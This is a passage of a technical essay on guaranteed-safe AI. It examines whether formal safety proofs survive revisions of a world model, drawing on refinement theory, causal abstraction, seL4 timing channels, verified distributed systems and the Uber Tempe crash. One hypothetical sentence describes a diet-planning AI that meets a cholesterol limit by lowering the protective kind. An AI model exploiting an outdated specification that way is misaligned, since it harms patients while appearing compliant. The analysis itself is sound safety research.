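The paper ranks specifications by how much safety each would provide if it worked, from Level 0, which is no specification, to Level 7, which would capture everything humans might want in every context. The ranking doesn't measure how well a specification would carry over to a new world model. A Level 7 specification might be hard to carry over because it would have the most terms to translate. Three of the levels depend on the world model in very different ways.

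At Level 3, engineers write limited safety properties by hand in a formal language. In the warehouse, "a person is in the robot's cell" is a formula that compares two variables. Its meaning also depends on the model, which defines what those variables stand for. A change of dynamics affects neither the formula nor these definitions. If a new set of states removes one of the variables, the formula no longer works and engineers have to rewrite it. A variable that keeps its name but changes its meaning is more dangerous. For example, if the new model counts somebody riding a forklift as part of the forklift, the formula still runs but no longer covers the rider.

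Level 4 is for concepts that nobody can define by hand. The specification is still a logical statement, but a trained neural network determines whether a concept applies. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) introduced a language for such specifications, called NESAL, and illustrated it with a car that has to brake at stop signs. Nobody can write a formula that picks out stop signs in camera images, so the specification includes a second network, trained only to detect stop signs, and requires the car's own network to brake whenever the second one detects a sign. A proof shows that the car's network meets this requirement, but whether the car brakes at real stop signs depends on how accurately the second network detects them.

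A neural predicate's meaning is in the network's weights, which are learned from training examples. How a revision affects it depends on the network's input. NESAL's stop-sign network takes images, which are observations, so a new set of states doesn't affect it, but the guarantee is then about images rather than the street. Dalrymple and colleagues describe networks that tie human concepts to physical states, which therefore take their input from S. If the new states have a different format, such a network can't process them, and engineers will notice. If the format is the same but the states are unlike any in the training examples, the network will still give an answer. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine learning methods tend to be confidently wrong in new situations.

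Some of a specification's meaning also lies in the code around a network. Requirements concern things like distances and people, but a network f works on lists of numbers that often can't be interpreted directly. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls this the "embedding gap". One function, e, turns the things into numbers, and another, u, turns the network's output back into something meaningful. People care about the whole component, u∘f∘e, so they need to specify e and u as well as the properties of f. *Vehicle* (Daggitt and Kokke, 2024) presents a language in which users write the specification once, and a compiler translates it for machine learning tools, automated provers and proof assistants.

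A revision can also go wrong at the embedding gap. If a new model uses centimetres instead of metres and nobody updates e, the network will receive 150 where it used to receive 1.5. The proof about f will still be correct, but it may no longer apply to what happens in the aisle.

At Level 2, the specification is in ordinary language, such as "never share a cell with a person", and a black-box AI system interprets it. This kind of specification adapts most easily to a new world model, because the system can reinterpret the sentence without anyone editing it. The system might even handle centimetres sensibly, as a human reader would. But ordinary language also provides the weakest basis for a proof, because nobody can prove how the system will judge a given state. Its developers can also change the meaning of the specification by updating the system, even if the sentence and the world model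 stay the same.

The paper sketches a definition of "harm" that takes much of its meaning from the world model. The definition starts with a causal model, in which equations describe how some variables affect others. It adds a variable for the outcome, a utility between 0 and 1 for each possible outcome, and a default utility that represents what is normal in the situation. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome with utility below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

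Suppose a bruise has a utility of 0.6, no contact has a utility of 1, and the default utility is 0.9. If the robot drives on and bruises somebody when waiting would have avoided contact, driving on caused harm. If a later model distinguishes bruises from concussions, each needs its own utility, and the old equations don't provide them. Revising this kind of world model therefore means revising the specification too, which makes it harder to keep facts and values in separate documents. Dalrymple and colleagues call this definition of harm only a starting point.

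### Do learned world models contain a "person"?

The states discussed so far have had names. Engineers can ensure this by writing the model themselves or by having a language model write it as a program. Dalrymple and colleagues think that such programs may be readable by default if the language model learned from human programmers' code. But much current research on world models concerns neural networks that learn to predict their surroundings. On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for world models, a trained black-box simulator is one step above having no world model.

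According to *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), the internal, or "latent", state of a learned model must summarise more of the world than the current observation, change over time in a way that helps predict what comes next, and reflect the consequences of actions. A long list of numbers can do all this without any one number meaning "person".

In most cases nobody has tried to give the numbers such meanings. According to *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (2026), existing neural world models are not trained to learn features that humans can interpret. Zou (2026), writing from a safety engineering perspective in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, similarly argues that designers don't typically build these models to represent safety-relevant meanings explicitly, so operating assumptions and safety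 constraints often stay outside them. Zou adds that a system's perception, planning, simulation and monitoring components may each interpret acceptable risk differently. Their interpretations of "person" could easily differ too.

A model that predicts a busy aisle well probably represents the people in it somehow. Engineers could train another network to read "person" from the latent state, which would be a Level 4 neural predicate. But retraining the world model can rearrange its latent state even when its predictions barely change. Even a routine update could therefore make the specification lose its meaning, and the engineers would have to train and check the reading network again.

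Some researchers are trying to design world models with nameable states from the start. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* proposes a model whose state is a list of truth values, one for each human-chosen concept. The designers describe the environment in a temporal logic, with formulas such as "eventually at the goal". These formulas help the model learn to recognise the concepts in images from only a few weak labels per recording. They also specify the goal and replace the learned rule for how states change. People could write a safety specification directly in these concepts. However, the model must still learn to link images to concepts, and the list of concepts fixes the set of states, S. Adding one concept, such as "child", doubles the number of possible combinations of truth values and creates a new S.

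*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learning a predictive model together with a symbolic abstraction of it, and cites earlier methods that can measure the abstraction's error. The paper presents a research vision rather than a finished system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and describes them as still challenging to construct.

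A system can also invent its own vocabulary. *Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention* (2026) presents a system that creates predicates, with labels such as p₂, to describe its environment more compactly. It revises its rules only when a prediction fails. In a task called Lava Crossing, it used p₂ in its rules for both movement and death. The paper shows how the invented predicates line up with human concepts, and all of the rules are in readable logic, so a person can inspect them. But the system may revise the rules that give p₂ its meaning after any failed prediction, and somebody would then need to check that p₂ still refers to the same thing in any specification that mentions it.

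## Adding detail to a model: which guarantees survive

The mildest revision only adds detail. When the warehouse engineers switch from one-metre cells to one-centimetre cells, every new position still lies in some old cell, so the new model refines the old one rather than replacing it. Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines, has a well-developed theory of refinement, because programmers often prove something about a rough design and want to fill in the details without redoing the proof.

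Under the usual definition, given in *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009), one description of a system refines another if it permits only behaviours that the other also permits. Suppose a rough design lets the robot pass a shelf on either side. A finished program that always passes on the left refines that design, because the design permits passing on the left. A program that could also drive under the shelf would not refine it.

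In formal methods, the new model's states must match the old model's, and the new model must allow only what the old one allowed. A revised world model can easily meet the first condition and fail the second.

### Sound abstraction

Comparing two models that use different vocabularies requires translating between them. A simulation relation does this one step at a time. It pairs fine states with coarse states so that whenever the fine model can make a transition, the coarse model can make a matching one.

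Suppose a person in the coarse warehouse model can stay put or move to a neighbouring cell at each step, while a person in the centimetre model can move up to 100 centimetres. Someone at 330 centimetres, in the fourth cell, can get no further than 430, in the fifth, which the coarse model allows. But if people sometimes run and cover 200 centimetres in a step, they can get from 330 to 530, in the sixth cell. The coarse model doesn't allow this, so the simulation fails until the engineers let people in the coarse model move two cells at a time.

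Dalrymple and colleagues use a version of this idea for one of their most ambitious kinds of world model, which engineers would verify as a "sound abstraction" of the laws of physics. A footnote defines the term. X is the set of fine states and A the set of coarse ones (not the set of actions, as in the paper's appendix). The fine model moves by the dynamics f and the coarse model by the dynamics g. The abstraction relation, a : X → P(A), takes a fine state and returns the set of coarse states that match it. The abstraction is sound if

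f ⨟ a ⪯ a ⨟ g

The sign ⨟ means "do the left operation first, then the right one". On the left-hand side, the fine model takes a step and then a translates the result. On the right-hand side, a translates first and then the coarse model takes a step. The sign ⪯ requires the right-hand side to include every outcome the left-hand side can produce, but the coarse model may also allow outcomes that never happen.

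Because a returns a set, we can use it to handle ambiguous cases cautiously. A person standing in one cell with an arm across the line can match two coarse states, one for each cell, and the coarse model has to allow for both.

### Why "nothing bad happens" carries over

Leaving probabilities aside for now, suppose a verifier has shown that no run of the coarse model reaches a bad state, meaning one with a person in the robot's cell. To see why the fine model is then safe too, assume that one of its runs does end in a bad state.

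1. The last state of that run matches at least one coarse state that the specification bans.
2. By soundness, the coarse model can reach this banned state in one step from some match of the fine state before it.
3. The same reasoning applies to that earlier state, and so on back to a match of the state where the run began.
4. Read forwards, these coarse states form a run of the coarse model that ends in a banned state. The verifier showed that there is no such run, so the fine run cannot exist either.

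The argument also relies on two facts that the soundness condition does not establish. The fine run's starting state must match only coarse states that the verifier used as starting points, and every bad fine state must match at least one banned coarse state. If a fine state with a person trapped under a shelf matches no coarse state with a person in it, step 1 fails and the proof does not cover that person, however closely the two models match on movement.

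Probability bounds carry over in much the same way. If the centimetre model's predictions, once translated, always stay within the coarse model's limit of 0.001 per step, the ten-step bound of 0.00996 also holds for the centimetre model. The engineers have to check that the models match, but they don't have to repeat the whole proof on 4 million combinations of positions.

### Why "something good happens" may not

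Suppose the specification also requires the robot to reach a charging dock in the last of the aisle's twenty cells. In the coarse model the robot moves forward one cell per step, so it arrives after at most 19 steps. The fine model adds a battery, and the robot stops when the battery is flat. A simulation relation only requires the coarse model to match each move the fine model makes, so the check still passes if the robot stops. The safety proof still holds, but a robot whose battery runs out before the dock never reaches it.

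Clarkson and Schneider avoid this problem by treating a stopped system as one that repeats its last state forever. The coarse model would then need a move in which the robot stays where it is, and could no longer be used to prove that the robot arrives. Under conventions like this, a proof that every coarse run reaches the goal carries over to the detailed model. Mantel (2001) notes that most standard forms of refinement preserve both safety properties and liveness properties (requirements that something good eventually happens).

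Two problems remain. First, a coarse proof may show only that the robot *can* reach the dock by some route, and a pillar in the new model may block that route. This can happen because an over-approximation includes possibilities that the finer model rules out, and the route to the dock may be one of them. Second, goals and bans place opposite requirements on how fine states are matched to coarse ones. For a ban, every bad fine state must match a bad coarse state, whereas for a goal, every fine state that matches "at the dock" must really be at the dock. A robot that stops half a metre short of the charger breaks the second requirement, because it is in the right cell but is not charging.

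### Who supplies the relation?

Every result so far starts from the relation a, which maps each state of the new model to the old states that match it. De Blanc intended φ to do the same. The tests for a and φ are also similar, except that the footnote's condition applies in one direction instead of two and allows no error. The condition also comes with no method for finding a, whereas de Blanc had a program that searched for φ. Sometimes no suitable a exists. De Blanc's corridor has no sound abstraction that respects the sensor, because three moves to the right reach the end of the old corridor but not the end of the new one.

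More often there are too many candidate translation maps between the coarse model and the detailed one. A coarse model with a single state, in which anything may happen, is a sound abstraction of every model but can't be used to prove anything useful. Even a relation that counts a forklift's rider as part of the forklift can be sound about how things move. Formal methods can be used to work out what follows from a translation map, but they don't supply one that keeps the meaning of "person".

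For physical quantities, the map can be easy to get. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) builds coarse models of systems such as a pendulum and a four-dimensional planar robot from recordings of how they move. The method divides the continuous state space into regions and uses the data to compute upper and lower bounds on the probabilities of moving between them. These bounds hold at every point of each region, with a level of confidence that the user chooses. A lower bound on the probability that the coarse model meets its specification is then also a lower bound for the real system. In the paper's experiments, some of these lower bounds were 25 percentage points higher than those from a leading earlier method.

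The method assumes, among other things, independent noise in each coordinate and a known limit on how sharply the system's response can vary between nearby states. It also takes as input a labelling function, which assigns to each state the properties that the specification mentions. A label for a pendulum can be a range of angles, but defining the label "person in the robot's cell" for a warehouse is most of the problem that de Blanc wanted to solve.

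### The forklifts

Suppose the engineers do have a good map from new states to old ones, and the new warehouse model still uses cells but adds forklifts. A forklift is present throughout 20% of runs and absent from the rest. People step aside for forklifts, so they enter the robot's cell more often when one is there. Deleting the forklift from a new state gives the matching old state, so "in the robot's cell" means the same thing in both models.

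| | Share of runs | Chance of entry per step | Chance of entry in ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a forklift | 20% | 0.003 | 0.0296 |
| Without a forklift | 80% | 0.0004 | 0.0040 |
| All runs together | 100% | 0.00092 | 0.0091 |

The first two results in the last column come from the same formula as before; for example, 1 − 0.997¹⁰ = 0.0296. The third is their weighted average, 0.2 × 0.0296 + 0.8 × 0.0040.

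In the old model, the chance of an entry was at most 0.001 in every step, whatever had happened before. With a forklift present, the chance is 0.003, so the old model is not a sound abstraction of the new one and the certificate does not carry over. But the average risk over ten steps is still below the limit of 0.01.

The engineers could have arrived at the old figure by counting entries over many runs, finding 0.00092 per step, and rounding up. In the old vocabulary, the forklifts would show up only as a tendency for entries to cluster. After one entry, the chance of another in the next step is about 0.0021, because a run with one entry probably has a forklift in it.

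Whether the robot meets its specification depends on whether "a probability of at most 0.01" refers to all runs taken together or to each situation the robot may face. The old model had only one kind of run, so both readings gave the same number. It also had no predicate for "with a forklift", so nobody could have written down the difference. The loss resembles the one in the example of the will with two nephews, except that here both readings are well defined.

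The formal definition doesn't settle the question, because ψ takes the worst case over whatever the model allows, and engineers can model the same warehouse in different ways. If they model the forklift as a random event with a probability of 20%, the result is 0.0091 and the robot passes. If they treat it as a possibility with no probability attached, as Dalrymple and colleagues would treat human behaviour, the result is 0.0296 and the robot fails. If they allow a range for the share of runs with a forklift, the robot passes as long as the top of the range is below about 23%.

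A good reason to judge each situation separately is that someone who works only on forklift shifts faces nearly three times the permitted risk, and safer conditions on other shifts do not help them. But the limit cannot apply to every situation that a more detailed model can describe. With enough detail, the model will always include a situation in which an entry is almost certain, such as the moment when a person has already lifted a foot to step into the cell, so no robot would ever pass. People therefore have to decide which situations the limit applies to, and decide again whenever a refinement adds a new distinction.

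### Guarantees that compare runs

Clarkson and Schneider discuss the same ambiguity in contracts for computer services. "The mean response time in each execution is less than one second" is a condition that each run meets or breaks by itself. They call this a trace property, where a trace is the record of one run. "The mean response time over all executions is less than one second" is a condition on the whole set of runs, because a few slow runs are acceptable if enough others are fast. They call this a hyperproperty.

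Refinement never breaks a trace property, because if every run in a set meets a condition, the runs left after removing some still meet it. Refinement can, however, break a hyperproperty, such as a limit on average risk. If the warehouse stops working shifts without forklifts, every remaining run was already possible, but the average risk rises from 0.0091 to 0.0296.

Confidentiality is the best-known example of a guarantee that can fail when detail is added. Suppose a system holds a secret bit and outputs a 0 or a 1, and its description allows either output whatever the secret is. Someone who sees the output learns nothing about the secret. A version that always outputs the secret bit is a correct refinement, because the old description allowed each of its runs, but it reveals the secret every time. The leak is visible only by comparing the runs in which the secret is 0 with those in which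 it is 1.

This matters for guaranteed-safe AI because Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow specifications to include hyperproperties. A world model often leaves a choice open because the modelers don't know how it is made. A proof of confidentiality can then rest on the false assumption that either option could really occur. Suppose the warehouse robot must also not reveal which of two shelves holds controlled drugs, and the old model allows its first trip of the day to go to either one. If a better model shows that the first trip always goes to the shelf with the drugs, anybody watching the robot can tell which shelf that is. The new model is a sound refinement of the old one, and the collision proof carries over to it, but the secrecy proof doesn't.

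Clarkson and Schneider show that the hyperproperties that survive refinement are exactly the subset-closed ones, which hold for every subset of a set of runs whenever they hold for the whole set. For example, observational determinism requires any two runs that initially look the same to an outsider to keep looking the same. Removing runs can't create a pair that breaks this rule. Generalized noninterference is not subset-closed. For any two runs, it requires a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the publicly visible events of the other, and a refinement may remove this third run.

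Engineers could therefore protect a confidentiality proof by choosing the first kind of definition, but observational determinism also rules out harmless randomness that outsiders can see, such as the order in which a scheduler runs two tasks. When both models are available, software can sometimes search for a mapping between them that preserves the guarantee. For example, *Secrecy-preserving Refinement (NuSMV)*, a case study for the automated checker HyperQB, involves finding a mapping from one program to another that preserves noninterference.

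A refinement can also add things for an outsider to observe. In *A Case Study in Information Flow Refinement for Low Level Systems*, Guanciale, Baumann and colleagues (2022) study a separation kernel, a small program that keeps the other programs on a computer apart. They consider refinements that add state variables, which may give an observer new powers or open side channels, meaning unintended ways for information to leak, such as through the time an operation takes. Subset-closure does not help here because it only covers removing runs from a fixed set of observations.

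### What the robot's own actions change

The average of 0.0091 also holds only if the robot has no influence on the forklifts. If the robot can call for a pallet and a forklift brings it, the share of runs with a forklift may rise past 23% and push the average over the limit. In general, a model that predicts well when people only observe the environment may become inaccurate once the system acts in it.

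Researchers in causal abstraction study when a coarse model stays correct under interventions, which set a variable to a chosen value. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) define an "exact transformation" using a map τ from detailed states to coarse states and a map ω from detailed interventions to coarse ones. For every intervention the detailed model allows, carrying it out there and translating the outcome with τ must give the same probabilities as translating the intervention with ω and carrying it out in the coarse model. Exact transformations can be chained, so a team that revises its model twice can combine the two translations into one.

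Rubenstein and colleagues give cholesterol as an example of a failed transformation. Doctors once thought that the total level in the blood affected the risk of heart disease. Some trials found that raising the total increased the risk, and others found the opposite. According to the consensus that Rubenstein and colleagues cite, the total consists of two kinds with opposite effects: LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on the risk, so raising the total has no single effect. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) states the general rule that if two detailed interventions translate into the same coarse one but have different effects, the coarse model cannot match both.

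A specification written in the old terms can lead to harm here. Suppose an AI system plans diets and has to keep patients' total cholesterol below a limit, and the new model divides cholesterol into two kinds, one of them protective. The total is still well defined as the sum of the two, and the old proof may still be correct, but the system can meet the limit by lowering the protective kind.

Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue in *Abstracting Causal Models* that exact transformations are too permissive. Because τ and ω are separate, a convenient ω can hide a real difference between the models, and so can convenient probabilities. They propose a series of stricter definitions. In one, τ alone determines how interventions translate. A stricter one considers every potential intervention instead of only those on an approved list.

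In one of their examples, there are 99 voters in three groups of 33, and a campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. Within each group, the advertisements affect everyone's chance of voting in favour in the same way. A coarse model that records only each group's vote total is an exact transformation as long as the advertisements are the only interventions. If somebody could also fix voter 3's vote, it would be unclear what that intervention corresponds to in the coarse model.

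The stricter definitions seem right for guaranteed-safe AI. An approved list of interventions is a guess about what the system will do, and a capable system may find an action that isn't on it. Engineers who rely on such a list would need a separate proof that the system can't act outside it.

### When the models only roughly agree

Exact agreement is rare outside small examples. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, extend the theory to coarse models that are only nearly right. One of their examples is El Niño, a climate pattern that summarises winds and sea temperatures over a large part of the Pacific. A model with a few coarse states gives useful but imperfect predictions about it. They define how far a coarse model may deviate from the detailed one, though they still take τ as given. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) likewise treats the map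 and its error separately. Its basic definition accepts any map that reaches every coarse state, and an error measure quantifies how badly the map distorts the model's predictions.

Control theorists have similar results for systems with random disturbances. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, describes functions that bound how far a system's path is likely to stray from that of its finite abstraction. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (2026) pairs the states of two models when the typical distance between their outputs is at most ϑ. The typical distance is the q-th root of the average of the distance raised to the power q.

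A safety proof can use a bound like this only if the specification leaves a margin. Suppose a coarse model shows that the robot always stays at least 50 centimetres away from people, and that ϑ is 5 centimetres with q = 2. Markov's inequality then limits the chance that the two models differ by 50 centimetres or more at any one moment to (5/50)², or 1%. Over ten steps, this can add up to 10%, which is ten times the robot's whole allowance. Nazeri and colleagues note that adding up errors over time can make bounds too cautious for long tasks, so they put the uncertainty into each transition of the coarse model.

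Some researchers want to learn the coarse model and the map together. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that, if the learned equations don't respond too sharply to small changes, the error of the learned abstraction is at most a constant times a score of the learned model. From this bound, engineers could tell that they have a good summary of the warehouse, but not which of the summary's variables, if any, means "person".

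In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty measures for detecting bad maps, using ten simulated systems for which the correct high-level explanation was already known. They built each map by hand, then broke either the detailed model or the explanation to see which measures would detect the damage. Measures that only compared predictions with observations were unreliable. The only reliable ones were causal measures that also involved intervening on the variables the map left out, to check that those variables made no difference. Their own new measure passed every test and could converge after as few as 30 interventions.

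In the warehouse, the forklift is such a variable. Observing the aisle would confirm the figure of 0.00092 indefinitely. Deliberately bringing in a forklift could reveal the difference, but it would take far more than 30 trials. Thirty ten-step runs with a forklift would produce about one entry on average, too few to distinguish a risk of 0.003 from one of 0.0004 with any confidence. Unlike warehouse engineers, Méloux and colleagues had a complete list of the variables that a map could leave out, because their systems were simulations.

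## Real systems whose models proved incomplete

Outside a simulation, nobody has a complete list of the variables a model leaves out. Engineers discover them one at a time, sometimes only after a failure. This happened with a formally verified operating-system kernel, a group of formally verified distributed systems, and a self-driving test car that had no formal proof.

### A kernel without a clock

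seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. Its developers proved, with software checking each step, that its code behaves as an abstract model of the kernel prescribes. They also proved that the kernel can enforce confidentiality, so that one program can't learn another's data without permission.

According to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), the confidentiality proof rules out leaks through the stored state that the processor officially exposes to software, to the extent that the kernel accounts for it. The proof explicitly excludes timing channels, which leak information through how long an operation takes. It could hardly have included them, because the approach "has no concept of time" (*Can We Prove Time Protection?*, 2019). The requirement is written in terms of what is stored and who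 may read or change it, so it cannot express that a read took longer than usual.

Real processors keep recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories. They also execute instructions speculatively, before it is clear whether the results will be needed. Both practices leave traces that can reveal information. For example, if one program changes the contents of a shared cache, another may run faster or slower, and its user can infer something about the first program from the difference. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two groups of processor flaws that made it practical to steal data using such traces.

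The disclosures drew attention to a gap that specialists already knew about. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) lists timing attacks, including one published in 2006. Sison explains that caches lie below the traditional interface between hardware and software, which has never specified how fast the hardware works.

The proof therefore no longer covered the full confidentiality requirement, since it did not address a leak that was now widely known. Engineers have continued to extend the older proof to new processors. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announces a version for 64-bit Arm chips and describes it as preventing an application from "learning information without authorisation", under listed assumptions. Most readers would take that phrase to include information learned by timing, but the formal definition excludes it.

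### Time protection

In *Time Protection*, Ge (2018) argued that operating systems should protect programs from timing leaks, much as they already protect each program's memory. The kernel gives each program its own part of the large caches outside the processor's cores. The caches inside a core can't be divided this way, so the kernel clears them whenever it switches between programs. It then waits until a fixed time, late enough for the slowest possible switch, before starting the next program. Otherwise, the length of the switch could itself reveal information.

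Some existing hardware made this impossible. Sison reports that Ge tested x86 and Arm processors and found that none could clear every cache and buffer in a core, so the kernel could not close some timing channels. As well as correcting their model, the researchers tried to change the hardware it described, by asking for a new contract between hardware and software. Together with ETH Zürich, they now have an experimental processor with an instruction that clears the state inside a core and waits, and a large cache whose parts the kernel can resize and clear separately. The new guarantee depends on hardware like this.

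The new instruction also reduces the detail the model needs. On older processors, a kernel can try to clear a cache by filling it with other data. To prove that this works, the researchers would need to know exactly how each cache chooses what to discard, which Sison considers rather intrusive to ask of a manufacturer. With a clearing instruction, they only need to assume that the instruction works.

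The Trustworthy Systems group at UNSW Sydney, which includes Gernot Heiser, has led the work. Its collaborators include Gerwin Klein and Toby Murray, who worked on the original seL4 proofs. According to the timeline on its *Time Protection* page, the group published the concept in August 2018 and won a grant that November to verify it between 2019 and 2021. A formal definition followed in 2023. The group was still working on the proof for the kernel in September 2026.

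*Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) explains one reason for the delay. The kernel leaves traces in caches too, so the team has to prove that, while serving a program, the kernel touches only that program's part of memory. To restore coverage, the team originally planned to add a running record of touched addresses to the abstract model. But many existing proofs rely on memory reads changing nothing, and in the new model each read adds an address to the record. After the team had repaired some of the damage, more than 685 breakages remained in proofs of the kernel's older properties.

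The team dropped that plan. They now fix the permitted addresses in advance and try to prove that the kernel's internal references never point outside them. Sison describes the proof for the abstract model as "in progress".

The result must then carry over to the real C code, which behaves as the abstract model prescribes but touches extra addresses. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4’s Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, works on this step. He asks how to prove that a program stays within its part of memory, given that another program with the same behaviour provably does. The old refinement proof doesn't settle this, because its definition of "same behaviour" did not include which addresses a program touches.

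Time protection also made the term "may influence" ambiguous. The earlier proofs used all-or-nothing policies, in which one program either may or may not influence another. Suppose a program may receive data through shared memory but not send anything back. In the old model reading is harmless, but in the new one it changes the cache, which the sender can detect. "May influence" now covers several routes, and a policy that permits some of them must exclude the others. This loss of meaning is small, and the 2023 definition lets people write the finer policies, but proving that the kernel's new communication mechanisms enforce time protection is among the next steps Sison lists.

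A different gap appeared when researchers tried to verify a program that runs on top of seL4. They had to assume that the kernel responds to requests as its reference manual describes. The proofs show that the code matches the abstract model, but Sison found that nobody had proved that the abstract model matches the manual. The gap came from using the proofs for a new purpose that required facts they had never established, not from any change in the processor.

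### Verified programs and the code around them

The seL4 developers knew their model left out time. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for omissions that developers might not have noticed. They studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Each runs on several computers and has to keep their copies of some data consistent.

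The researchers read the code and specifications and wrote test cases. They also built a tool that made the network and disk misbehave in ways that real ones can, for example by delivering a packet twice or writing only part of a file. They checked each system for bugs they had found in the others and for bugs known from unverified systems.

They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in what they call the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools. They found no mistakes in the protocols themselves in more than eight months of searching. Protocols are hard to get right, and even mature unverified systems have many bugs in them.

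All eleven shim bugs came from a mismatch between the verified code's assumptions about its surroundings and the shim layer's actual behavior. Five involved communication, three disk operations, and three limits on resources such as memory.

Chapar is supposed to guarantee that any client that can see an effect can also see its cause. In one test, a client stored a request and a second client stored a reply to it. The network then delivered an older update again, which overwrote the request, so a third client could read the reply but not the request. Chapar's algorithm was designed for a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. The terms "update" and "cause" were still well defined. Once the model includes duplicate packets, the proof no longer holds, and rerunning the verifier would not restore it because the servers did violate the requirement.

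The researchers classified five of the eleven bugs as producing incorrect results, as this one did. The other six only made servers crash or stop responding. The Verdi and Chapar proofs were not intended to show that servers keep responding, so they did not cover these failures.

One crash came from code that a tool had generated from Verdi's verified program. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that called itself once per missing request ran out of memory. The model used in the proof did not include memory, so it set no limit on how many times the function could call itself. IronFleet avoided a similar problem with packet sizes because its developers had proved that every message fits into a packet. It had the fewest unverified components of the three systems, and the researchers found no shim bugs in it.

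IronFleet's specification was more controversial. It did not require a server to carry out each request exactly once, although the server did so. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the code that removes duplicates, and the program still passed verification. They considered the omission a bug, since most applications would expect the guarantee. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that "linearizability", the property they had claimed, did not include this guarantee as they understood the term. They added a comment to the source code to make this clear. A verifier can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what "linearizability" should mean.

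The seven-line change also suggests a test for lost coverage. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that automatically disables parts of a program and reruns verification. If verification still succeeds, the specification may not cover what the disabled part was for. The test can only reveal gaps that the programmers had already thought about when they wrote the code. It would not have revealed Verdi's memory problem, because Verdi had no memory-limiting code to disable.

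Developers had fixed six of the 16 bugs by the time the paper appeared. Verdi's developers had found two of these on their own during the study. For one of them, they only improved the error handling, so a server still couldn't send a very large update to another server that had fallen behind.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The crash shows what can happen when a safety rule depends on categories that don't fit the situation. It is not evidence against proofs, because nobody had formally verified the vehicle's software.

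Roughly, the car had to change its plan if another object's predicted path crossed its own. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, describes how the software predicted these paths. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", then combined the typical goal of that category with the object's previous tracked positions. For example, an object classified as a vehicle would usually have the goal of driving along its lane.

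Two things were missing. The software had no goal of crossing the road for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, though it could predict such a crossing from the person's movement if it tracked them steadily as a pedestrian. And whenever an object's category changed, the software ignored its history and treated it as new. The recorded data show both problems:

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
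|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

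The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the software changed her category, it predicted that she was standing still, until the change 1.2 seconds before the impact. When it kept the same category for a moment, it predicted that she was moving along the road rather than walking across it.

The NTSB's explanations of these errors are not entirely consistent. In one sentence, it attributes both the wrong category and the wrong predicted path to the absence of a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it says the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not assign them the goal of crossing. The second explanation fits the NTSB's technical description better.

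Changing an object's category is a very small change of ontology, and in this case nothing about the object's past needed translating. A position on the road is the same whether a vehicle or a pedestrian occupies it, whereas the middle cell of de Blanc's corridor did need translating. The developers had tied information that every category shared to a label that could change several times a second.

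The software's treatment of unknown objects made things worse. When it could not identify an object, it classified the object as "other", assumed it would stay where it was, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. A verifier that accepted an empty set of predictions as safe would make the same mistake.

Of the three losses, this case most closely matches a loss of coverage. The car could obey the rule about crossing paths and still drive towards somebody, because the rule applied only to predicted paths. The rule was always well defined, and there was no proof to lose.

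People at Uber knew that pedestrians jaywalk, but the software's list of goals did not include jaywalking. The company's vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, their human operators told investigators that they had encountered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained operators to watch for them.

The incomplete model was one cause among several. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and that Uber's poor safety culture contributed. The software also waited one second after recognising the emergency, and it was designed not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a collision. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. Volvo's system had its own way of recognising pedestrians and could have served as a crude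 run-time monitor. In Volvo's simulations, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

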